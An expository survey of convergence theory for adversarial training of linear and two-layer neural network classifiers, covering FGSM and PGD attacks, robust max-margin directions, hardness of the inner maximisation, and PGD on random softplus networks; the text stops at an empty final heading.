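# Convergence theory for adversarial training of shallow neural networks

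## What adversarial training is and what "convergence" can mean

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its inputs. It alters each training example to raise the network's loss (the number that measures how badly the network does on that example), updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples, and repeats both steps. Ordinary training skips the first step and fits the network to the original examples. Adversarial training has been the standard defence for image classifiers since the late 2010s, but the theory came later. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) still described the method's convergence properties as unknown, and much of the work since then concerns linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer.

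Adversarial training is motivated by adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they are almost identical to inputs it classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They argue that this happens because many small changes add up. A linear score w·x changes by w·δ when the input changes by δ. If each of d coordinates may move by ρ and the weights have average size a, an attacker can shift the score by ρad, which grows with d even though no coordinate moves by more than ρ. Training on a mixture of clean and altered digits reduced the error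 on altered digits to 17.9%.

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later theory uses. Write f_W(x) for the output of a network with weights W on input x, and ℓ for the loss. Given n training examples (x_i, y_i), the problem is

min over W of (1/n) Σ_i max { ℓ(f_W(x'), y_i) : ‖x' − x_i‖ ≤ ρ }.

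The number ρ is the attack radius. The norm is usually either ℓ∞, which lets every coordinate move by at most ρ, or ℓ2, which limits the Euclidean distance. Finding the worst x' for each example is the inner problem, and choosing W is the outer problem. If some W makes the whole expression small then, by definition, no alteration within the radius does much damage on the training set, whatever method an attacker uses to find it. (Mądry and colleagues wrote the average over the whole data distribution rather than over n examples. That difference comes back below, under test error.)

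Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practice substitutes an attack that follows gradients. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. In the ℓ∞ case they look like this:

```
FGSM
  x' = x + ρ · sign( ∇_x ℓ(f_W(x), y) )

PGD, K steps of size α
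  x'_0 = a random point within ρ of x (or x itself)
  for k = 0, ..., K−1:
      x'_{k+1} = Π( x'_k + α · sign( ∇_x ℓ(f_W(x'_k), y) ) )
  return x'_K
```

Π moves a point back to the nearest allowed input, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each coordinate to within ρ of its original value. For ℓ2 attacks, theorists usually drop the sign and step along the gradient itself. (The steps climb the loss; "descent" in the name refers to the negative loss.) FGSM finds the true worst input if the loss is linear over the allowed set, and becomes less reliable as the gradient varies more within that set. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps per example on MNIST, so each weight update required 40 extra gradient computations.

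Both methods are first-order adversaries, meaning attackers that use only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attacker will do much better than PGD, because PGD runs from many random starts ended at similar losses. They acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated inputs with a much higher loss.

The full training loop puts an attack inside gradient descent on the weights. This is essentially the version in Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*:

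```
start from random weights W_0
for t = 0, ..., T−1:
    inner loop:  for each i,  x'_i = attack(x_i, y_i, W_t)
    outer loop:  W_{t+1} = W_t − η · ∇_W (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_{W_t}(x'_i), y_i)
```

The outer step treats the altered inputs as fixed data, even though they depend on W_t. For FGSM, this leaves the gradient unchanged almost everywhere, because the sign function's derivative is zero except at zero, where it is undefined. For an exact inner maximiser, Danskin's theorem on differentiating a maximum justifies the step under smoothness conditions that common networks do not quite meet.

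### The network and the loss

The two-layer network of the theorems is

f(x) = Σ_{r=1}^{m} a_r σ(w_r·x).

It has m hidden units. Unit r takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector w_r, applies a fixed function σ, the activation, and contributes to the output with weight a_r. A constant coordinate in x can play the part of a bias. Most of the theorems train only the hidden weights W = (w_1, ..., w_m) and leave the a_r at random starting values, half of them positive and half negative on average. Three activations recur:

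- ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0);
- leaky ReLU, σ(z) = max(sz, z) with a slope s between 0 and 1, so that a unit still responds a little when z is negative (at s = 1 the network is linear);
- softplus, σ(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU.

With labels y = ±1, the usual loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^{−y f(x)}). It depends only on the signed score y f(x), which is positive when the network classifies x correctly. The loss is close to zero for a large positive score, equals log 2 ≈ 0.693 at a score of zero, and grows about linearly as the score becomes more negative. Some of the papers use a squared loss or a general convex loss instead.

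### Why both loops are hard

The outer problem is not convex, so gradient descent on W has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest loss. Convexity fails even with one hidden unit, f(x) = σ(wx), where σ is the ReLU, the input is x = 1 and the label is +1. The unit outputs zero for negative w, so the loss is constant at log 2 there. At w = 0 the slope drops from 0 to −1/2, and the loss falls as w increases further. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so this loss is not convex. Gradient descent that starts at a negative w stays there because the gradient is zero.

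The inner problem is not concave, so gradient ascent on x' can stop at a point that is only locally the worst. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the optimal adversarial example is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also point out that the maximum is inside the average, so each training example has its own maximization problem.

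An invented network shows what can go wrong. Let the input have one coordinate x that the attacker may change, plus a constant coordinate equal to 1. Four ReLU units give

f(x) = 6σ(1) − σ(x) + σ(−x) − 15σ(−x − 0.2) = 6 − x − 15·max(−x − 0.2, 0).

The only training example is x = 0 with label +1, and ρ = 1, so the attacker may choose any x' between −1 and 1.

| Altered input x' | Score f(x') | Logistic loss |
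|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | 5.007 |
| −0.2 | 6.2 | 0.002 |
| 0 (original) | 6 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.007 |

At x = 0 the score decreases slowly to the right, so the gradient of the loss points right. FGSM jumps to x' = 1, and PGD started at 0 ends at the same point. The loss there is 0.007, so the network appears robust, but at x' = −1 it confidently gives the wrong label, with a loss about 745 times as high. PGD from a random start finds this point 40% of the time, because any start to the left of −0.2 moves left, so a few restarts would probably expose the error. Moving the kink from −0.2 to −0.9 and raising the coefficient from 15 to 120 leaves the scores at both ends unchanged but reduces the success rate of a random start to 5%.

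The outer loop does not immediately fix this either. At x' = 1, the fourth unit, which causes the hole, has zero output and zero gradient, so the weight update does not change it. The hole remains at least until changes in the other weights reverse the attack's direction.

### Attack loss and worst-case loss

The attack loss is the average loss on the inputs produced by the attack used in training, while the worst-case loss is the average of the true inner maxima. Gao and colleagues call these the surrogate loss and the robust loss. The attack loss can never exceed the worst-case loss. In the example, the attack loss is 0.007 and the worst-case loss is 5.007.

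The attack loss is also awkward to minimise because, as Gao and colleagues observe, it need not be continuous in the weights. If the gentle slope at x = 0 were almost flat, a tiny change in the weights could switch the FGSM point from 1, where the loss is near 0.002, to −1, where it is near 6.

Trained networks show the same gap. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained an 18-layer network with FGSM on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Within one pass through the data, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. Attacks with more than one step can also fail to reveal the weakness. After the collapse, accuracy against a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%. Ten-step PGD can likewise miss the worst alteration, so it gives only an upper limit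 on worst-case accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion got the same collapse in a convolutional network with one hidden layer and four filters (small weight patterns that the network slides across the image), so depth is not the cause. The loss under PGD grew about tenfold while the loss under FGSM fell. The network was small enough for them to inspect the filters, and they found that one had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero made the input gradients largely consistent again.

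Shallow networks are worth studying partly because they are simple enough to analyze but complex enough to fail in interesting ways. They are also easier to handle mathematically. The gradients of a two-layer network fit on one line, and the weights of a very wide one stay so close to their starting values during training that the network behaves almost like a linear function of them.

### Five things that "converge"

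Papers on adversarial training use the word "convergence" for at least five different claims.

1. *The attack reaches a maximum.* Here the weights stay fixed, and the question is whether PGD ends at a local maximum of the loss over the allowed inputs or, much better, at the global one. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, study the local version for a softplus network with random weights, as at the start of training. A local maximum may be worth very little. In the example above, x' = 1 is one, and PGD converges to it perfectly well.

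2. *The attack loss becomes small.* This is a claim about the outer loop, and often only about the best weights somewhere along the run rather than the last ones. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier results for nonlinear networks guarantee a small loss against the attack in the inner loop without analysing how well that attack does its job. How much such a guarantee is worth therefore depends on the attack. The definition that Gao and colleagues use even admits an "attack" that returns every input unchanged, in which case the attack loss is the ordinary training loss.

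3. *The worst-case loss becomes small.* Now the guarantee covers every attacker within the radius, first-order or not. With the logistic loss it also converts into a count. If some allowed alteration makes the network misclassify a training example, the worst-case loss on that example is at least log 2. A worst-case loss of 0.01 therefore leaves at most 0.01/0.693, or about 1.4%, of the training examples open to attack. An attack loss of 0.01 gives no such bound, unless one can also show that the attack comes close to the global maximum.

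4. *The robust test error becomes small.* The robust test error is the probability that a new example, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, has some allowed alteration that the network misclassifies. A low worst-case loss on the training set does not settle this. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, describe a phase of adversarial training in which the robust test error climbs quickly while the robust training error keeps falling. They also allow noisy labels. Even the best possible classifier may then have a high robust error, and the sensible target is the error of that classifier rather than zero.

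5. *The direction of the weights settles.* Suppose a linear classifier w gets every training example right under every allowed alteration. Doubling w then lowers the worst-case logistic loss, and doubling it again lowers the loss further, so no finite w is best and the weights can grow without limit. What can converge is the direction w/‖w‖. The natural candidate for the limit is the direction with the largest robust margin, which is the smallest signed score of a norm-1 classifier over all allowed alterations of the training inputs. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, treat the choice of direction (the "implicit bias" of the training method) and the speed at which the loss falls (the "optimisation error") as separate questions, and the answer to one can be good while the answer to the other is bad.

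## Linear classifiers, where the worst attack has a formula

For a linear classifier, the worst allowed alteration has a one-line formula. The attack loss therefore equals the worst-case loss, and there is no inner loop to analyse. Many problems can still arise in training, but they all come from the outer loop.

### The attack in closed form

When the attacker adds δ to the input x, the signed score y w·x changes by y w·δ. The worst δ makes this change as negative as possible within the allowed radius.

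Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate can move by ρ independently of the others. The worst choice is δ_j = −yρ·sign(w_j), which lowers the score by ρ|w_j| in coordinate j and by ρ‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst move goes straight against w, and the score falls by ρ‖w‖₂. The same pattern holds for any norm: the damage is ρ times the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. The dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, write out the attack for every p:

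δ_j = −yρ · sign(w_j) · |w_j|^{q−1} / ‖w‖_q^{q−1}.

The worst-case logistic loss under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ρ‖w‖₁)).

FGSM finds this maximum in a single step, because the gradient of the loss with respect to x always points along −y w. The formula is convex in w, since the exponent is convex and log(1 + e^u) is convex and increasing in u. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck on a plateau the way it can with a single ReLU unit.

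The new term resembles the ℓ1 penalty that statisticians add to a loss to push weights towards zero. But here it is inside the logarithm, so its effect on the weights shrinks as an example becomes safely classified. It also has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, which causes most of the difficulties discussed below. The ℓ2 version, ρ‖w‖₂, has a kink only at w = 0.

### The robust max-margin direction

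On robustly separable data, where some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed alteration, only the direction of the weights can converge. The largest robust margin is

γ_ρ = max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of min_i ( y_i w·x_i − ρ‖w‖₁ ),

and the w that attains it is the robust max-margin direction, u_ρ. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary max-margin direction, to which ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss converges.

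For ℓ2 attacks, the subtracted term is ρ‖w‖₂, which equals ρ for every unit vector. It lowers all margins equally, so u_ρ is the ordinary max-margin direction, and adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training. For ℓ∞ attacks, the direction can change because ‖w‖₁ varies among unit vectors, from 1 when only one weight is nonzero to √d when all weights have equal magnitude.

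A dataset from Feng and Paudice shows the change. It has two examples, x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and ρ = 1/4. For any w with a nonnegative second weight, x₁ has the lower score, so it determines the margin. Ordinary training then tends to the direction of x₁ itself, which is (2, 1)/√5. Under attack, the robust score of x₁ for nonnegative weights is

w₁/2 + w₂/4 − (w₁ + w₂)/4 = w₁/4.

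The second weight contributes nothing, because the attacker can cancel x₁'s second coordinate exactly. The best unit vector is (1, 0).

| Direction | Ordinary margin | Robust margin at ρ = 1/4 | Radius at which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1)/√5, ordinary training | 0.559 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0), adversarial training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both directions withstand the attack at ρ = 1/4, and adversarial training increases the robust margin by about 12%. For radii between 0.417 and 0.5, only (1, 0) withstands it. For ρ below 1/4, the robust direction is proportional to (1/2 − ρ, 1/4 − ρ), so it turns gradually from one row of the table to the other as ρ rises from 0 to 1/4. Above 1/4, the second weight stays at zero because a feature smaller than the attack radius cannot improve the robust margin here.

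### Under ℓ2 attacks, the same destination but sooner

If ℓ2 adversarial training has the same destination as ordinary training, it is fair to ask what it gains. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that it gains speed. One of their examples has a single input x = (1, 0) with label +1 and a bad starting point w = (0, c). Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the second input coordinate is zero, and the first weight grows only like log t. The margin of w/‖w‖ reaches ρ when the first weight reaches ρc/√(1 − ρ²), which takes roughly exp(ρc/√(1 − ρ²)) steps. (The printed theorem has the larger exponent c/(1 − ρ), which this calculation contradicts, but the number of steps is exponential in c either way.)

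The attack changes the input to (1, 0) − ρw/‖w‖. Its second coordinate is negative, so every update shrinks the bad weight. With ρ = 0.5 and a step size of 1, adversarial training reaches a margin of 0.5 after 6 steps from c = 10 and after 11 steps from c = 20. Ordinary training needs about 320 steps from c = 10 and about 100,000 from c = 20.

The general argument is easiest to see for the Perceptron, a classical algorithm that updates only on examples it gets wrong. In the adversarial version, w changes only if the robust score y w·x − ρ‖w‖ is zero or negative, and the update adds yx − ρw/‖w‖. Suppose that all inputs have norm at most 1 and that a unit vector w* has ordinary margin γ > ρ. Then:

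- each update raises w·w* by at least γ − ρ;
- each update raises ‖w‖² by at most (1 + ρ)², because the cross term is twice the robust score, which is not positive.

If the weights start at zero, then after T updates they satisfy T(γ − ρ) ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √T(1 + ρ), so T is at most ((1 + ρ)/(γ − ρ))². With γ = 0.5, the bound is 25 updates at ρ = 0.25 and 841 at ρ = 0.45. Once the updates stop, the classifier labels every training example correctly even under attack.

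For the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss falls at the rate log²(t)/t, with a factor of 1/(γ − ρ)². General theory for convex functions with kinks guarantees only a rate of 1/√t. The faster rate is possible because the only kink is at w = 0 and the weights soon stay a fixed distance away from it. Once the average worst-case loss drops to log(2)/n, no training example can be successfully attacked. Reaching this point takes a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ρ).

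This speed depends on the gradient update as well as the altered examples. Suppose the outer step instead returns an arbitrary linear classifier that fits all the original examples and every altered example so far. Charles and colleagues construct a two-point dataset on which this procedure can keep returning small-margin classifiers for a number of rounds exponential in d.

In experiments on two synthetic discs of points and on the Iris flower data, adversarial training quickly reached margin ρ and then slowed to the logarithmic pace of ordinary training. It also lowered the ordinary training loss faster than ordinary gradient descent did, although it was not minimising that loss.

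### Under ℓ∞ attacks, a new destination and a slow approach

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training converges to the robust max-margin direction. According to Feng and Paudice, the distance between w_t/‖w_t‖ and u_ρ shrinks at the rate 1/√(log t), provided the step size is exponentially small in √d. For a 28 × 28 image, √d is 28 and e^{−28} is about 7 × 10⁻¹³, which is far smaller than any step size used in practice. The condition has an unspecified constant in the exponent, so this figure only gives an idea of scale.

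Feng and Paudice removed the condition in 2026. On any robustly separable dataset, with any constant step size, the distance shrinks at least as fast as log log t / log t, up to a constant that depends on the dataset and the step size. To prove this, they split the weights into a part along the robust direction and a perpendicular remainder, w_t = v_t u_ρ + r_t, and show that v_t grows much faster than r_t.

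*Growth along u_ρ.* Write λ_i = 1/(1 + exp(robust score of example i)), a number between 0 and 1 that is small for safely classified examples. One update is

w_{t+1} = w_t + η Σ_i λ_i ( y_i x_i − ρ·sign(w_t) ).

(This uses the sum of the losses in place of their average, which only rescales η.) Each vector in brackets has an inner product of at least γ_ρ with u_ρ, because sign(w_t)·u_ρ cannot exceed ‖u_ρ‖₁. So v_t rises by at least ηγ_ρ Σ λ_i. The λ_i cannot all be tiny either: whatever r_t is, at least one training example has a robust score of at most γ_ρ v_t. Otherwise, tilting u_ρ slightly towards r_t would increase the margin, which is already as large as possible. That example has λ_i ≥ ½exp(−γ_ρ v_t), and adding up the increases gives

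v_t ≥ (1/γ_ρ) · log(1 + ηγ_ρ² t/2).

*Comparison points.* To control r_t, Feng and Paudice choose points w̃_t along u_ρ that grow at this same logarithmic pace. Because the loss L is convex,

‖w_t − w̃_t‖² ≤ 2η Σ_{s<t} [ L(w̃_s) − L(w_s) ] + Σ_{s<t} ‖w_{s+1} − w_s‖².

Large step sizes normally make the last sum too large for the proof to work. Here the length of an update is at most a constant times Σ λ_i, and the same λ_i increase v_t, so the sum of squares is at most a constant times v_t. The losses at the comparison points fall like 1/s and add up to about log t, so ‖r_t‖ is at most of order √(log t). Dividing by v_t recovers the rate of Li and colleagues, now for every constant step size.

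The sharper rate needs better comparison points. For a final time T, Feng and Paudice shift them sideways by a vector of length about log log T, chosen so that the examples nearest the boundary have almost the lowest loss any sideways shift can give them. They start the comparison at time exp((log log T)²), when the cruder bound limits r_t to order log log T. From then until T, the total loss of the comparison points exceeds that of the actual weights by at most a constant, and the squared updates have a finite sum. So r_T is at most of order log log T.

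The two-point dataset shows that this rate is the best possible in general. After the first update, both weights are positive, and x₁ pushes only the first weight, while x₂ pushes both, less strongly as its score rises. The first weight grows as 4 log t and the second as 4 log log t, up to bounded corrections. By these leading terms, the second weight is still 19% of the first after a million steps and falls to 1% only after about 10²⁸¹ steps.

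This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a ratio of 19% already gives a robust margin of 0.246 out of a maximum of 0.25. The worst-case loss also falls at a rate of 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, which is much faster than the direction converges.

### Datasets that defeat every step size

That 1/t rate holds for each fixed dataset, but its constant depends on the dataset, and Feng and Paudice show that no choice of step size can tame it. For any radius ρ between 0 and 2 and any time budget T > 64/ρ, they construct one training example with label +1,

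x = (2, 1/q, ..., 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small coordinates.

Its length is √5 for every T, and w = (1, 0, ..., 0) attains its robust margin of 2 − ρ. Yet for every constant step size, gradient descent started from zero has a worst-case loss of at least log(1 + ρ/192) after T steps.

The small coordinates are far below the attack radius, so their weights ought to be zero, which is exactly where the attack term has its kink. When such a weight is slightly positive, the attack term pushes it down by ηλρ, past zero, and then back up at the next step. Each nonzero weight lowers the robust score, and there are 16T⁴ of them. With a large step size, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the robust score, while the oscillating weights subtract at least ηρT²/2. If the step size is small enough to make the oscillation harmless, the first weight barely grows in T steps.

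At ρ = 1 the guaranteed loss is only 0.005, which is consistent with a classifier that withstands the attack. The proof gives a much larger bound for long budgets. With ρ = 1 and T = 1,000, step sizes below about 0.0001 leave a loss of at least 0.51, and larger ones leave a loss above 24. For comparison, a classifier that outputs zero for everything has a loss of 0.69. The construction settles what a general theorem can guarantee, but it needs 16 trillion dimensions for this budget, so it has little bearing on any real dataset.

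The loss on such a dataset also rises at infinitely many steps, even though it tends to zero if training continues indefinitely. For ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, an earlier theorem that Feng and Paudice restate shows that a large step size can make the loss oscillate at first, but after some finite time it only falls. With a step size proportional to T, the loss is about 1/T² after T steps.

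The two results for adversarial training do not conflict, because the 1/t theorem holds for a fixed dataset as t grows, while the negative theorem uses a dataset chosen after T is fixed. Training on that dataset well past T would eventually produce the 1/t decline, but the constant in the 1/t bound involves ρ√d, which here is about 4ρT², so the bound is useless at time T. For a run of 10T steps, the negative theorem would use a different, larger dataset.

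The dependence on dimension comes specifically from ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 bound of Charles and colleagues contains only γ − ρ and the step size, so it does not worsen with dimension when inputs have norm at most 1 and the gap γ − ρ is fixed. Zou and colleagues' general guarantee for ℓ∞ attacks does depend on the dimension d. To bring a classifier initialized at zero within ε of the loss of a reference classifier w*, their analysis uses a step size of at most ε/(16d) and at least 16d‖w*‖²/ε² steps.

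### When no classifier is perfect

Everything so far assumes that some linear classifier is right on every example under every attack. Zou and colleagues drop this assumption. They allow labels with no fixed relation to the inputs and measure success against OPT, the lowest robust test error that any linear classifier (or halfspace) achieves. Their guarantees hold with high probability given enough training data, for the best weights along the run. They assume that the inputs do not pile up near any decision boundary, in the way that a standard Gaussian does not. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the robust test errors are:

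| Training loss | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | √OPT | d^{1/4}·√OPT + d^{1/2}·OPT |
| Sigmoidal | OPT | d^{1/4}·OPT at worst |

The square root comes from a trade-off. The vector w needs a length of about 1/g to give a small loss to correctly labelled points at distance g or more from the boundary. Mislabelled points then have a loss of about 1/g each, which adds about OPT/g to the average. Points closer than g make up a share of about g and add about g to the average. The total g + OPT/g is smallest at g = √OPT.

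The sigmoidal loss avoids this because it levels off at 2, which limits the loss from a badly mislabelled point. It is not convex, and the training procedure rescales the weights to norm 1 after every step.

For ℓ∞ attacks, these bounds are weak at realistic dimensions. With d = 784 and OPT = 1%, the logistic bound is about 81% before constants, which is worse than guessing. The sigmoidal bound is about 5%, but its theorem covers only radii up to order d^{−3/4}, or roughly 0.007 here, and requires the best classifier to make almost no errors on unaltered inputs. The ℓ2 bounds are more convincing. The logistic result also improves if the best classifier's boundary stays at least a fixed distance γ₀ from every input, including those it misclassifies. For a radius of (1 − ν)γ₀, the error is then about OPT/(νγ₀), with no square root.

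### Exact learning curves for ℓ2 attacks

Upper bounds such as these do not specify the loss at a given step. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates it for a class of linear models that includes least squares and logistic regression. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussians, and training uses streaming stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one fresh example per update. As d and the number of examples grow in proportion, the random learning curve concentrates around the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations.

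Least squares shows what the attack does to the dynamics. Let e = w·x − y be the error in predicting a number y. An ℓ2 attacker can move the prediction by ρ‖w‖ in either direction and moves it away from y, so the worst-case loss is ½(|e| + ρ‖w‖)². If e is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average is

½s² + √(2/π)·ρ‖w‖s + ½ρ²‖w‖².

The gradient of this with respect to w is the gradient of the ordinary loss ½s² times (1 + √(2/π)·ρ‖w‖/s), plus w times (ρ² + √(2/π)·ρs/‖w‖). The first factor acts like a higher learning rate, and the second like a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero. Both factors change during training, and for a fixed ρ they depend only on the ratio ‖w‖/s, which Sabelli identifies as the quantity that governs the dynamics. When training converges, the limit solves a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the limiting ratio.

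For Gaussian inputs from a single class, Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the adversarial loss. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example's gradient vanishes at the solution, so the updates shrink as the weights approach it. Under attack, an example with e = 0 still has a loss of ½ρ²‖w‖² and a nonzero gradient, so a fixed learning rate keeps moving the weights even when they are close to the minimiser. Feng and Paudice's rising losses have a different cause, since their gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step and has no sampling noise.

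Sabelli's remedy is a learning rate that adapts to the current state. At each update, the Polyak step size minimises the resulting distance to the minimiser, while exact line search minimises the resulting loss. Line search is greedier and can be the worse choice, particularly when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Both schedules are idealised because they require quantities that nobody knows during real training, such as the minimiser.

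## What a gradient attack finds in a two-layer network

One hidden layer is enough to lose the formula of the linear case, and with it the guarantee that a gradient attack finds the worst input. Take the network

f(x) = 1 − 3·max(0, x − 0.5)

with label +1, original input 0 and attack radius 1. At x' = 1 the score is −0.5, so the attacker can flip the label. But the ReLU unit is off for every x' below 0.5, so the score there is constant and the gradient at the starting point is exactly zero. PGD started at 0 never moves, and neither does FGSM.

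A uniformly random start lands in the useful region, between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of the time, so twenty restarts would all miss it with a probability of only 0.3%. The chance of landing there is much smaller in high dimensions. If the input has 100 coordinates, the attacker can move anywhere in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, and the unit responds to just one coordinate, then a uniformly random start in the ball turns the unit on with a probability of about 4 in 100 million.

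Replacing ReLU with softplus or leaky ReLU would fix PGD's failure here, because the gradient at 0 would be small but would point in the right direction. Adding many units with random weights would also help, because about half of them are active at any given input, so the gradient almost never vanishes. The positive results below rely on one or both of these facts.

### Which problem is hard

The hardness results in this area concern several problems. The basic one is verification, which asks whether a given ReLU network produces an acceptable output for every allowed input. A successful attack is a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) points out that this result covers networks with one hidden layer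 but allows any number of outputs. It proves that the problem is still hard with one hidden layer and a single output, for any set of allowed inputs that contains an open set, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer and not from an awkward choice of inputs.

Adversarial training involves an optimisation version of this problem. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha and colleagues, 2017) uses the result of Katz and colleagues to show that maximising the loss over a box of alterations is NP-hard for some ReLU networks.

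For two-layer networks, there is a short argument from the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. It asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible running between them. Give the network one input per vertex and two ReLU units per edge:

f(x) = Σ_{edges ij} [ σ(x_i − x_j) + σ(x_j − x_i) ] − c = Σ_{edges ij} |x_i − x_j| − c.

Let the original input be 0, the label −1 and the ℓ∞ radius 1. The sum is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the box, where every x_i is 1 or −1. At a corner, an edge contributes 2 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. With c = 2k − 1, the attacker can flip the label exactly when some division of the vertices cuts at least k edges. An efficient exact attack on two-layer ReLU networks would therefore solve the maximum cut problem efficiently.

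Some approximate versions are also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the size of the smallest ℓ1 change that fools a network with n neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is roughly 7. Froese and colleagues note that this result needs an unlimited number of layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, for networks that apply the same narrow block repeatedly, approximating the worst-case output within some fixed additive error is NP-hard at width 4 for ReLU and at width 6 for a class of smooth activations.

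These theorems all concern worst-case networks, so an attack could still work on most networks. Adding noise to a hard network apparently does not make it easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues this for exact verification. But it is much easier to find just a local maximum on a network whose weights are entirely random.

### PGD on a random softplus network

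Deng and colleagues analyse this easier task for a single example (x, y) and an ℓ2 attack of radius ρ. Their assumptions are:

- the network has m softplus units, with each w_r drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate and each a_r equal to ±1/√m at random;
- the loss is (y − f)², and |y − f| stays between two positive constants over the whole allowed ball;
- m is at least of order d^{5/2};
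- ρ is below order (log m)^{−2}, and the step size η is below both order (log m)^{−2} and ρ²;
- PGD starts at a uniformly random point inside the ball and steps along the gradient itself, not its sign.

With high probability, PGD then comes within order η^{1/2} of a local maximum in order η^{−2} steps. This maximum lies on the boundary of the ball, so the attack uses its whole budget.

Ignoring the unspecified constants, d^{5/2} is about 17 million hidden units for 28 × 28 images. The radius must be below about 0.004, while an image with pixel values around 1 has norm 28. The largest allowed step size is then about 0.00001, and η^{−2} is about 6 billion steps. Even then, the guarantee is weak, because √η equals ρ at that step size. Getting within a tenth of the radius requires an η 100 times smaller, which makes the bound on the number of steps 10,000 times larger. Practical attacks take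 between 7 and 40 steps. The theorem proves that the search is polynomial, but it doesn't explain why so few steps seem to be enough.

The proof follows the attack's path from inside the ball to its surface. If δ is the alteration to the input x and g is the gradient of f at x + δ, then the gradient of the loss there is 2(f − y)g.

Inside the ball, the factor f − y is bounded away from zero by assumption. The other factor, g, is a sum of m random vectors a_r σ'(w_r·(x + δ)) w_r. Every unit contributes to this sum because the softplus derivative σ' is always positive. With high probability, the length of g is at least a constant and at most of order √(log d) at every point of the ball simultaneously. The loss therefore has no stationary point inside the ball, and each interior step raises it by at least order η. Since the loss is bounded, the path must reach the sphere.

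On the sphere, PGD can stop where g is parallel to δ, since the projection then cancels the step. For ρ below order 1/log m, every such point is a strict local maximum or a strict local minimum of the loss along the sphere, rather than a saddle. Three terms determine the curvature of the loss along the sphere. The network's second derivative is at most of order log m, the squared loss adds a term of order log d, and the bending of the sphere contributes ‖g‖/ρ, with the same sign in every direction. The last term dominates when ρ is this small.

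*Avoiding the minima.* PGD does not spend long near a local minimum, because g barely changes direction within a small ball, so a path that starts inside reaches the sphere on the side where the loss is higher. Each further step raises the loss by at least order η² until the path is close to a local maximum, which gives the bound of η^{−2} steps. From then on, the squared distance to the maximum shrinks at each step by a fraction proportional to η, until it is of order η. If the step size then decreases like 1/s, where s is the number of further steps, the squared distance also goes to zero like 1/s.

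Deng and colleagues also prove a stronger result for ρ below a smaller threshold, which they do not give explicitly. In that range, the loss has only one local maximum on the sphere. All candidate maxima lie in a region where the loss curves downward, and two separate maxima would require a lower point between them, which this curvature rules out. The single local maximum is therefore the global one, so PGD finds the true worst input.

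### The scale of the inputs

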